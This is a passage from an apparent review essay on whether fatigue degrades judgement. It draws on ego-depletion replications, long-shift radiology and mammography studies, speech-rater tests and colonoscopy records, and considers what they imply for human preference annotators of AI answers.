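Baumeister's main complaint about the replications is that they make the tiring part of the session too short. He explains that laboratories usually pay participants by the half hour and must also fit the welcome, the instructions and the final test into the session.

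The 2021 data partly support this. On a seven-point scale, depleted people rated their fatigue at 3.29 and the others at 2.89, so the tasks had barely tired them. Depletion was also larger among people who reported more fatigue. However, participants gave these ratings after the final test, and those who felt they had done badly may have blamed tiredness. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study doesn't show whether ego depletion exists.

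It is hard to see what would count as a failed replication on Baumeister's terms. He regards a failure as genuine only if the experimenters first depleted their participants. But he and Vohs also wrote that people usually cannot report being depleted, and that self-reported fatigue is the closest thing to a reliable measure of depletion. Without a better measure, a defender of the theory can always answer a null result by saying that nobody was depleted.

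Junhua Dang, who had criticised Hagger's task, later ran two large replications. Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The first task was the Stroop task, in which people typically name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They found a small but significant effect of 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding people who might have answered the second task at random.

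Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, then made the first task much more demanding. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from something that suddenly appears, before taking a test of holding back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

Baumeister thinks this result should settle the debate in favour of ego depletion. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist whose laboratory had failed to find the effect, accepts the result in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* but disagrees about what it means. In his view, Dang's team produced ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century and which makes people less willing to exert themselves rather than unable to. He and Baumeister cite some of the same field evidence,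 such as doctors prescribing more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day. But he argues that a result from half an hour of hard work cannot vindicate the many published studies that used only a few minutes.

Inzlicht's argument is stronger, and the 2008 paper supports it. Vohs and colleagues wrote that mental fatigue typically follows several hours of tedious work, whereas tasks of less than ten minutes often produce depletion. They reported depletion after four minutes of choosing items for a gift registry, and noted that this was probably too brief for mental fatigue. Depletion was therefore distinguished from mental fatigue by the claim that a few minutes of effort drain a general store and noticeably weaken whatever a person does next, and that claim has failed. There is little reason to expect 35 quick choices to be an exception.

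Mackworth's observers showed their first decline after about half an hour, so in a task as long as Dang's, participants may simply have been paying less attention.

### A day of hard mental work

Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account*, had people do two mental tasks for six and a quarter hours, with a new letter appearing every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the letter's colour told people whether to judge it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. In the other, they compared each letter with an earlier one. For 24 people, the judgement they had to make in the first task changed 12 times in every 24 letters, and in the second task they compared each letter with the one three back. For the other 16, the judgement changed once in every 24 letters, and they compared each letter with the one just before it.

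After each block of 24 letters, everyone made four choices between €50 and a smaller reward. The €50 involved a delay, half an hour of the letter-switching task, half an hour of cycling, or a risk of getting nothing. The smaller reward involved little or no delay, effort or risk. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

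Over the day, people doing the hard tasks increasingly chose options that involved less delay or less of either kind of effort, but their choices about risk showed no such shift. People doing the easy tasks showed no significant change. Boredom and the passing of time cannot easily explain the difference, since both groups spent the same hours on the same kinds of task.

The comparison also bears on decision fatigue, because everyone made about 1,400 choices over five sessions of 70 blocks each. If choosing itself wore people down, those with the easy tasks should also have drifted toward the low-cost options. No such drift was detected, which suggests that hard thinking matters more than the number of decisions, though a modest drift could have been missed with only 16 people in that group.

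The usual signs of fatigue did not distinguish the groups. Accuracy declined slightly in both but stayed above 80%. Ratings of tiredness rose about equally, so asking people how tired they felt would not have revealed who was choosing differently.

Wiehler and colleagues proposed that the shift results from a build-up of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signalling chemical. On their account, hours of mental control make glutamate accumulate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that such control relies on. Too much glutamate outside the cells can disrupt signalling, and they suggested that the brain limits the build-up by making further control more effortful. Earlier theorists had suggested that self-control uses up blood glucose, but this fits poorly with the common view that the brain's total energy use stays roughly constant whatever a person is thinking about.

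Brain scans partly supported this. By the end of the day, people with the hard tasks had more glutamate in that region than people with the easy tasks, and the groups did not differ in the visual cortex. But the gap arose mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, whereas under the theory, it should have risen in the hard group. After seeing the data, the researchers suggested that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's glutamate in the morning.

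A second measure, of how freely glutamate and the related chemical glutamine diffuse, did rise in the hard group as predicted. People with a larger rise tended to shift further toward low-cost choices, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with glutamate concentration was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Wiehler and colleagues call their results correlational and say that only an experiment that manipulates glutamate could confirm the cause.

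The change in choices has firmer support than the chemistry, because the same laboratory had already found a shift toward immediate rewards in an earlier day-long study. But the change may not carry over to preference annotation. Wiehler's participants chose how long they would wait or how hard they would work, whereas an annotator does no less work by picking answer A over answer B and saves effort mainly by reading both less carefully. The experiment provides mixed evidence on whether fatigue makes people put less effort into their decisions. People with the hard tasks did not choose faster as the day went on, but their pupils dilated less while they decided, which the researchers interpret as less effort per choice.

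## Tests of radiologists and exam raters on cases with known scores

Radiologists and exam raters often have years of practice, unlike most people in laboratory experiments. Researchers can test them on the same set of cases with known answers when they are fresh and again when they are tired. Because the cases are the same, any drop in accuracy when they are tired cannot be due to harder cases.

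### Radiologists before and after a day's reading

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, gave 20 fully trained (attending) radiologists and 20 residents, who are still training, the same 60 bone examinations twice, once before any clinical reading and once after a day of it. Thirty of the examinations showed a single fracture, ranging from moderate to very subtle, and readers rated their confidence in their findings.

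The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a reader would rate a randomly chosen fracture case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Average accuracy fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it, so the number of such pairs that readers would put in the wrong order rose from 11 or 12 in 100 to about 15. If the evidence follows the normal curves used earlier to explain signal detection, d′ fell from about 1.70 to 1.48, or 13%.

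According to HealthExec's *JACR*, the loss of accuracy came equally from missed fractures and false alarms. That suggests tired readers were less able to tell fractures from normal bone, whereas observers in watch-keeping experiments mostly grew more cautious. However, in AuntMinnie's *long shifts may reduce radiologists ability to focus* (2010), the researchers describe their sample as "just sufficient" to detect the effect.

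Krupinski suspected that the readers' eyes were the cause. After work, readers made larger errors in accommodation, the eye's adjustment of focus for distance, and were slightly more short-sighted. They spent no more time on each examination than in the morning. However, *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* (Krupinski, 2014) reports that eye-tracking on some of the images showed readers viewing them for longer late in the day and taking longer to first look directly at a fracture.

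In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues showed 22 radiologists and 22 residents 100 chest scans, half of them containing a small lump in the lung. Each scan played as a moving sequence of 20 slices at a preset speed. Accuracy again fell after a day's work, as did the readers' control over where their eyes pointed, measured by the angle at which the two eyes settle in the dark.

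This result, with a p-value of 0.02, is less secure than it looks. An earlier conference paper, *Is diagnostic accuracy for detecting pulmonary nodules in chest CT reduced*, reported what appears to be the same test with 40 readers. Their accuracy was 0.86 when rested and 0.83 when tired, with an inconclusive one-tailed p-value of 0.09. The later paper, which reported a significant result, added four readers and may have used a different analysis.

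*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a third test by the team, in which 20 radiologists looked for injuries on CT scans after eight hours of work. Their accuracy for major fractures was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.944 scored by 20 rested readers in earlier studies. Major fractures may be too obvious for tiredness to matter. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s also conflict, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Some found that readers detected fewer lung nodules at the end of the day, and others found no change.

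A pooled comparison of several older studies found a similar small loss among readers of mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. The readers had worked one session in the morning and one in the afternoon, and their accuracy was slightly but significantly lower in the afternoon. The studies were not designed to examine fatigue, and they cannot separate the effect of the time of day from the effect of the work already done.

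Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that Krupinski's team never tested whether the readers with the most fatigue or eye strain were also the ones whose accuracy fell, so the focusing errors could have caused the missed fractures or could just be another result of a long day. If they were the cause, the finding may apply less to preference annotators, because reading ordinary text on a screen demands less of the eyes than spotting a hairline fracture.

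### Trainees and specialists

Residents seem to lose more accuracy than attending radiologists. In the CT test, residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the attending radiologists showed no significant change. Krupinski told AuntMinnie that she had expected the opposite, and suggested that experienced readers may have learned to notice when they are tired and adjust. Residents also have less regular hours, so they might have been more tired.

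Because each group had only 22 people, a significant drop in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ. In a smaller study with a similar result, reported in Health Imaging's *Experience matters*, Henry Zhan and colleagues had ten residents read complex CT examinations for an hour when fresh and an hour when tired, at least three weeks apart. Second-year residents found far fewer abnormalities when tired, and fourth-year residents declined least. With ten people spread over three years of training, one or two unusual readers could produce that pattern.

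Preference annotators vary widely in experience too, but a radiologist's skill comes partly from seeing the same kinds of abnormality thousands of times. An annotator whose questions range from tax law to poetry may never get that kind of practice.

### Changes within a single sitting

Comparing the start and end of a day doesn't show how performance changes during a test. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed data from six earlier studies, including both of Krupinski's, to look for changes from the first case in a sitting to the last.

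One of the six used a British set of 160 difficult mammograms, 66 of which showed cancer. Eight experienced readers (four radiologists and four specially trained radiographers) read the set three times, once with earlier X-rays on film, once with digitised copies of them, and once without any earlier X-rays. They read 27 cases at a sitting.

The table gives the estimated changes over a sitting, in percentage points for hits and false alarms. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

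| Cases | Number in a sitting | Hits | False alarms | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | −3 | −9%* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | −5 | Not recorded |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | −27* | −18%* |
| US mammograms | 50 | −7 | −7 | −23%* |
| UK mammograms | 27 | +15* | −8* | −16%* |

The three longest tests gave mixed results, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues take them as evidence that performance may change over a sitting in the way theories of vigilance predict. Readers of the bone X-rays improved as the sitting went on, raising far fewer false alarms while missing hardly any more fractures. The UK mammogram readers also improved and may have been warming up. However, an earlier analysis of the UK set found that they recalled fewer women for further tests as a sitting went on, which fits poorly with a large rise in hits. The chest X-ray readers may only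 have become more cautious.

The CT scans are the exception, because the share of scans with a nodule that readers rated as certainly normal rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25. If the rise reflects a real decline in performance, how far readers were into the test mattered far more than whether they took it before or after work. But the study used only a few case orders, so a run of faint nodules near the end could account for part of the rise.

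Pacing could also account for some of the loss of accuracy, since the scans moved at a fixed speed, like the pointer of Mackworth's clock. Krupinski's team suggested that letting readers control the display might protect their accuracy. The test included ten scans that readers could search freely, but the team used these to measure search time, which did not change over the day. The test therefore offers little evidence on whether control preserves accuracy.

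Readers sped up in every test with timing data, whether their accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, so speed alone was again a poor guide to quality.

### Raters of recorded speech

Educational Testing Service runs the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. In one part, test takers speak into a microphone, and human raters score the recordings. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules that differed in shift length and in how long raters scored without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 responses, of which 5,446, or about 76 per rater on average, had "true" scores assigned in advance.

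Accuracy was high overall. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate and more consistent, and they also completed more work. The best schedule for accuracy and consistency was a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Comparing schedules in this way can help an employer choose one, but it doesn't show when in the day errors occur.

Rating speech is closer to preference annotation than searching for a fracture is. A speech rater listens to a piece of language, weighs several qualities against each other, and places it on a graded scale that she has to keep in mind and apply the same way all day. She must give a score every time, and competent raters can disagree. The same is true of an annotator who scores AI answers for helpfulness. A radiologist, by contrast, spends most of the effort looking for a fracture that is either present or absent.

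If a tired rater becomes more lenient, she gives higher marks to every recording she scores late in the day. Comparing two answers side by side protects against this directional error, because an annotator who becomes equally lenient toward both will still prefer the same one. It doesn't help if the annotator reads both answers less carefully or starts to favour the longer one.

Raters may become more lenient during a long marking session. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, asked four experienced teachers in Iran to mark 28 essays in three hours. Two marked them in one order and two in reverse, so differences between essays should roughly cancel out. The last 12 essays each teacher marked received higher scores than the first 16, and the last four scored highest. The teachers also wrote fewer comments as they went on. With four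 teachers and no true scores, it is unclear whether they became too generous at the end or had been too harsh at the beginning.

Other small studies found no effect of fatigue. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe one by Drave (2011), in which three people marked essays on a computer for four hours. They reported being tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. Bendig (1955) had students rate their food preferences on a nine-point scale and found that fatigue did not affect their reliability. This task was itself preference rating, but it took only 20 minutes, and people can say how much they like a food without much thought.

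Judging language can also shift people's standards without tiring them. Linguists have found that some ungrammatical sentences begin to sound acceptable to people after many repetitions, though Snyder (2000) reported this only for certain types of sentence. An annotator who reads hundreds of answers with the same stock phrasing might similarly stop noticing it, and rest might not restore her earlier standard if the cause is familiarity.

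### The laboratory effect

Radiologists taking a test know that their mistakes will not harm patients, and they see far more disease than on a normal day. Researchers call the resulting difference in performance the laboratory effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic. On average, they had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

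Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a different pattern among ten expert readers in Australia. Each reread 200 examinations from their own past work, and they tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, although few of the individual differences were significant. When they could see the woman's earlier X-rays, their ratings in the two settings agreed at 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. When another group read one set twice under identical test conditions, agreement was only 0.77. Soh and colleagues suggest that the 2008 readers did better in the clinic partly because they had computer assistance there.

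The way Soh's team chose the cases could explain the better test scores. About half the cancers in each set were ones that the same reader had missed in the clinic, where such misses were rare. Some of those misses would have been bad luck, so readers would probably catch a few on a second attempt even if they were no better at the task.

Neither study tested tired readers. If people do a little worse in a laboratory, they should do so both before and after work, so the difference between the two sessions will still be informative. But that difference could mislead if tiredness changes how people respond to being tested. A tired radiologist might try less hard because no patient is at stake, which would exaggerate the loss in performance, or try harder for an hour because researchers are watching, which would hide it.

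The high proportion of abnormal cases in these tests also makes it uncertain how well the results apply to the clinic. Between 41% and 76% of the cases in the tests that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed were abnormal, whereas breast screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women. Theories of vigilance predict a steeper decline when targets are rare, so performance should fall more in the clinic than in these tests. But if readers were only adjusting to an unusual set of cases, the changes would not occur in the clinic. A later trial in live breast screening found no fall in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch.

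Rare targets are a smaller concern for speech raters and preference annotators, and the lack of consequences may matter more. Annotators seldom learn how their labels are used, and no patient is waiting for a diagnosis, so in that respect their ordinary work is more like a radiologist's test than clinical practice.

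## Hospital records of image reading and colonoscopy

Hospital records show how people perform when real patients depend on them and disease is as rare as usual. But nobody controls which patients come early or late, so a change in performance over the day may be due to differences between patients. Researchers in English breast screening dealt with this problem by randomising the order in which readers saw cases.

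### The CO-OPS trial

In England's national breast screening programme, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually decides. Each batch contains the mammograms of 30 to 50 women, and readers typically finish a batch without a break.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explain that the two readers of a batch of mammograms normally work through it in the same order. If readers miss more cancers as they go on, both will be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader would not prevent the decline, but the two would be at their worst for different women. They should disagree more often, and the arbitration that follows should catch some cancers that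 both would otherwise have missed.

Earlier records gave some reason to expect a change within a batch. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre. The readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten, but the records included too few cancers to tell whether detection also changed. Records from eight centres then suggested that reversing the order of cases might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened. A trial would need about 1.1 million women to detect a gain that small.

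Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report the result for 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements: both readers forward, both backward, the first forward and the second backward, or the first backward and the second forward. The both-backward arrangement was included for blinding, so that a reader who noticed the reversed order still could not tell which group the batch was in.

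Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 0.4 more, which excludes the gain of 0.5 that the researchers had hoped for. Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in the first group and 3.48% in the second. Reversing the order didn't help even with the first and last five cases in a batch, where the benefit should have been largest.

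The simplest explanation is that readers did not get worse at finding cancer within a batch. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and laboratory observers usually show most of their decline within that time. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the other 16 centres showed no benefit either.

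The share of women that a single reader wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth. If both readers recall more women at the start, one might expect reading in opposite orders to spread the extra recalls over more women and produce more disagreements. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this did not happen because mammograms contain many slightly suspicious features, and two readers often worry about different ones. Their extra recalls would then fall on different women even when both began at the same end of the batch.

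### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, so the trial's data could also be used to study longer periods of reading. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined consecutive batches into sessions, ending a session when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. They analysed the first reader's decisions on 1,069,566 women, up to the 200th case in a session, which is two hours' work at the median of 36 seconds a case. They also estimated how many cancers readers had missed, using the 2,046 women whose cancers were found through symptoms in the three years after screening.

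Over the course of 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and almost half of that fall came in the first 40. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

The lack of a significant change does not rule out a modest loss. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a plausible range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Mackworth's observers detected about 10% fewer targets after half an hour. The trial's figures for 40 cases exclude a fall of more than 7%, so the mammogram readers did not lose as much as Mackworth's observers in their first half hour, but they could have over a full two hours.

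Recalls and reading times fell through the batch whether it was read in appointment order or in reverse, so they must have depended on the reader's progress through the batch. If recalls had fallen only because women with more suspicious mammograms tended to have earlier appointments, they would have risen when the batch was read in reverse. A labelling platform that sends the same items to two preference annotators could run this test by reversing the order for one of them.

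Differences between the women still explained some of the fall in recall. Over 40 cases, the odds of recall fell by 17% before the researchers adjusted for age and previous screening, and by 11% afterwards. The reversal also tests only for changes within a batch, and the researchers compared the two directions only up to the sixtieth case. For the next 140 cases, there is weaker evidence that differences between the women were not the cause.

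If quick readers who recall few women choose the longest sessions, they will dominate the late positions and make it look as though individual readers change as a session goes on. The researchers checked this by looking only at sessions of at least a given length, and found the same fall each time. However, readers chose when to stop, so the results apply to people who carry on because they feel able to, and might not hold for someone who has to finish a quota.

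### More caution or less ability

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in criterion, because the criterion rose with no corresponding change in d′. They explain the shift with a model of how people search for rare targets, in which a searcher has one threshold for giving up the search and another for calling something a target. In this model, when targets are rare, people give up sooner and demand more evidence, while d′ stays the same. A long run of normal mammograms might have the same effect, much as observers in watch-keeping experiments seem to learn how rare the signals are.

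Breaks partly reversed the shift. Readers' recall rate started at about 5% after breaks of at least eight hours, and at 4.7% when the analysis included breaks as short as 20 minutes. This also fits earlier research in which radiologists who read mammograms in uninterrupted batches recalled fewer women than those who read them one at a time, with no difference in cancer detection.

A reader who demands more evidence before recalling a woman should miss some cancers, even with the same ability. In the first session of the day, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the ninetieth. If a reader caught 80% of cancers at the start, d′ stayed the same and the evidence followed the normal curves used earlier, that shift would reduce the share caught to 76%. This loss, one in 20 of the cancers the reader would have caught, is small enough to go undetected in the English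 data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the actual loss may be smaller because English readers start out so willing to recall women that those they stop recalling have hardly any sign of cancer.

The Norwegian records show more of this effect. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They counted a session as over when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The first two columns of figures in the table are their estimates, adjusted for time of day and day of the week. The last two are calculated from those estimates by the method used for the earlier table of judges.

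| Case in the session | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 1.63 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 1.70 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 1.77 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 1.85 |

Over 300 cases, the Norwegian radiologists' ability to tell cases with cancer from cases without it barely changed, but they became steadily more reluctant to call a case suspicious. This reluctance accounted for almost all of the increase in missed cancers late in a session.

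The estimated falls in cancer detection were similar in Norway and England, although the two countries are sometimes contrasted. In Norway, cancers found per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 at the tenth case to 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%, compared with a central estimate of 8% in England. Only the Norwegian fall was statistically significant, perhaps because that analysis had nearly three times as many readings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to England's lower threshold for recall and slower reading, but the true difference may be small.

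The Norwegian data include no batches read in reverse order, and some cases were read first because staff already suspected cancer. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 of the first three cases in a session, and in 47.7 per 1,000 when they opened a single case and then stopped. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their model, but any suspected cases prioritized after that point would still exaggerate the later fall in cancers found.

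Another weakness works in the opposite direction. A cancer counts as missed in the records only if the other radiologist flagged it. Both radiologists normally read the images in the order the women were examined, so both could have grown more cautious about flagging by the time they reached the same woman. If both missed her cancer, it would not be counted.

The median time per case fell from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 seconds at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimated that this faster reading explained only 17% of the effect of a case's position on cancers found.

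The researchers give different advice based on these similar results. Backmann and colleagues suggest sessions of about 60 to 70 cases, whereas Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers continue to 200 if they wish. In Norway, false alarms fell by about 15 per 1,000 readings between the tenth and 200th cases, and detected cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer, which research on fatigue cannot determine. In a training study of breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers' overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans a batch, so a limit for mammograms may not suit more complicated images.

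An annotator checking AI answers for factual errors could shift in the same way. After a hundred error-free answers, she might flag only more blatant errors. She has less room to shift like this when she is choosing the better of two answers.

### The hour of the day

Recalls fall during a reading session, but in some records they rise over the course of the day. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied 97,671 screening mammograms. According to The Hospitalist, 18 radiologists read them at 12 sites in 2018 and 2019. Some were standard mammograms of four images each. Others used tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of thin slices through the breast and takes more effort to read.

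RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that, among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recall after tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. Over eight hours, that would more than double the odds. More experienced radiologists showed no increase with either tomosynthesis or digital mammography. Ana Lourenco, one of the researchers, suggests that experienced readers do more of the work automatically, while newer ones rely on deliberate effort that tires them.

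The result fits Krupinski's finding that residents lost more accuracy than attending radiologists after a day's work. But there were only 18 radiologists in total, so the less experienced group was small, and the hour of the day is a poor measure of how long a radiologist has been working.

English data show a weaker pattern in the same direction. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis of part of the CO-OPS data in which women whose mammograms were read in the evening or around midnight were 7% more likely to be recalled than other women. Cancer detection was not significantly associated with the time of reading.

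Recall rates can rise over the day and still fall within each reading session. A reader who takes several breaks becomes more willing to recall women after each one, and may also grow less confident toward evening. Researchers could cite either pattern as decision fatigue, since a tired reader might recall more women to be safe or call more mammograms normal to finish sooner.

### The end of a long shift

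Radiologists in hospitals and remote reading services may work ten or twelve hours, far longer than a screening session. In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Tarek Hanna and colleagues examined 2,922,377 scans that a company's radiologists read remotely in 2015. Later checks found 4,294 major errors, or about one per 680 scans.

Shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. A shift with more scans has more chances to contain an error, and the number of scans varied greatly between shifts, with a standard deviation of 60. If every scan carried the same risk, shifts with an error would average roughly 120 scans. The comparison is therefore not evidence that radiologists read each scan less accurately on busy shifts.

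The timing of the errors is more suggestive, because they peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift and occurred after nine hours on average. However, Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* gives nine hours as the average length of shifts with errors, compared with eight hours for shifts without them. Longer shifts have more scans, so that difference could again arise by chance alone. A peak after the tenth hour is harder to explain this way, because many shifts end before then.

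A peak in errors late in the shift does not show that time on task caused them. The researchers noted that a remote reading service probably handles more overnight and urgent scans than other practices. By the tenth hour of a night shift, readers have worked for a long time and lost sleep, and they may also be reading harder cases.

A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues, described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, compared error rates within long shifts. Residents read 8,062 scans on shifts of more than ten hours. The final report disagreed in a major way with 2% of their readings from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. These are rates per scan, so reading more scans in the last two hours would not by itself explain the difference. But residents may have hurried to finish before going home, or had different scans to read by then.

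A heavier workload can raise errors without performance declining over the shift, if people have less time for each scan. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted errors per 1,000 brain, spine and related scans at an American hospital. The rate was 1.34 on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on shifts of more than 28. It reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans, more than twice the lowest rate.

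Ivanovic and colleagues chose the boundaries between these groups to give the most statistically significant split, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. They also did not account for shift length or scan difficulty. They think busy shifts probably contain more simple scans, in which case the true effect of workload could be larger than these figures show.

A study of emergency reports also suggests that pace matters. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that senior staff corrected night reports no more often than daytime ones, although tired radiologists might be expected to make more mistakes. Radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital also required long rests before and after night shifts.

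Errors probably become more common near the end of very long shifts, but we cannot tell from these records how much of the increase comes from hours worked, lost sleep, hurry or differences in the cases.

### Colonoscopy lists

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor or specialist nurse) passes a flexible camera through the patient's colon and looks for growths, called polyps, while drawing the camera back out. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Every 1% increase in an endoscopist's rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer appearing between examinations.

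No second reader checks the whole colonoscopy, so nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed. The detection rate depends on which patients come in as well as on how carefully the endoscopist looks.

*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews early reports that detection during colonoscopy declines over the day. In 2009, Sanaka and colleagues reported that endoscopists found adenomas more often in the morning than in the afternoon. In 2011, Lee and colleagues reported that polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each hour of the day. Researchers usually attributed the decline to fatigue, but few measured fatigue.

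Gurudu and colleagues (2011) compared endoscopists who worked all day with those who worked half-day lists. Those who worked all day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning patients and 21.0% of afternoon patients. When different endoscopists covered the morning and the afternoon, the time of day made no difference. This suggests that the afternoon decline came from the work already done rather than the hour itself, although endoscopists and patients were not randomly assigned to schedules.

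Other hospitals found no decline with three-hour shifts, 45-minute appointments or a limit of six patients in four hours. These results do not show that the schedules prevented a decline, since there might have been none anyway. In one national screening programme, even with half-day lists, detection was lower in the second half of each session, from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. and from 4 to 6 p.m.

Raw figures from an English hospital misleadingly suggest a large decline in polyp detection after lunch. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* (Thurtle, Pullinger and colleagues, 2014) covers 2,576 colonoscopies in Norwich. Endoscopists found polyps in 46.4% of morning patients, 35.9% of afternoon patients and 37.2% of evening patients.

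Most of the difference in polyp detection between morning and afternoon came from the mix of patients. More than half of morning patients had been referred by the national bowel screening programme after a test found hidden blood, compared with 41% of afternoon patients and 20% of evening patients. Screening patients were much more likely to have polyps, and morning patients were also older. The raw odds of finding a polyp were 35% lower in the afternoon than in the morning. After adjustment for the type of patient, the endoscopist and other differences, the odds were 7% lower in the afternoon and 15% higher in the evening than in the morning. Neither adjusted difference was significant, and a patient's place in the list did not matter.

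The adjusted result is consistent with afternoon odds up to 28% lower, so it does not rule out a decline. Working conditions in Norwich were also favourable. Endoscopists usually did one colonoscopy session a day, with no more than five procedures and at least 30 minutes for each. Most evening endoscopists had probably worked a full day beforehand, but Thurtle and colleagues note that colonoscopy was only one part of their varied jobs.

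### AI assistance late in the day

If endoscopists miss adenomas because their attention slips, a computer might catch them, since it is unaffected by fatigue. Lu and colleagues tested this with data from two randomised trials of 1,780 patients in total at a hospital in Wuhan. Some endoscopists worked unassisted. Others used a system that marked possible polyps on the screen, one that warned them when they withdrew the camera too fast or left part of the colon unseen, or both.

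The researchers divided each half-day into an early part and a late part. Without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 13.7% of early patients and 5.7% of late ones. Their hourly rate rose from 9% at eight in the morning to 17% at ten, then dropped to 3% at noon. With AI of any kind, the rate barely fell, from 23.0% in early patients to 22.1% in late ones.

The trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, but not to a time of day. Patients examined later were slightly younger and fewer of them had come for screening, although the researchers adjusted for both. The figure for later patients without AI is based on only 15 patients with adenomas out of 263.

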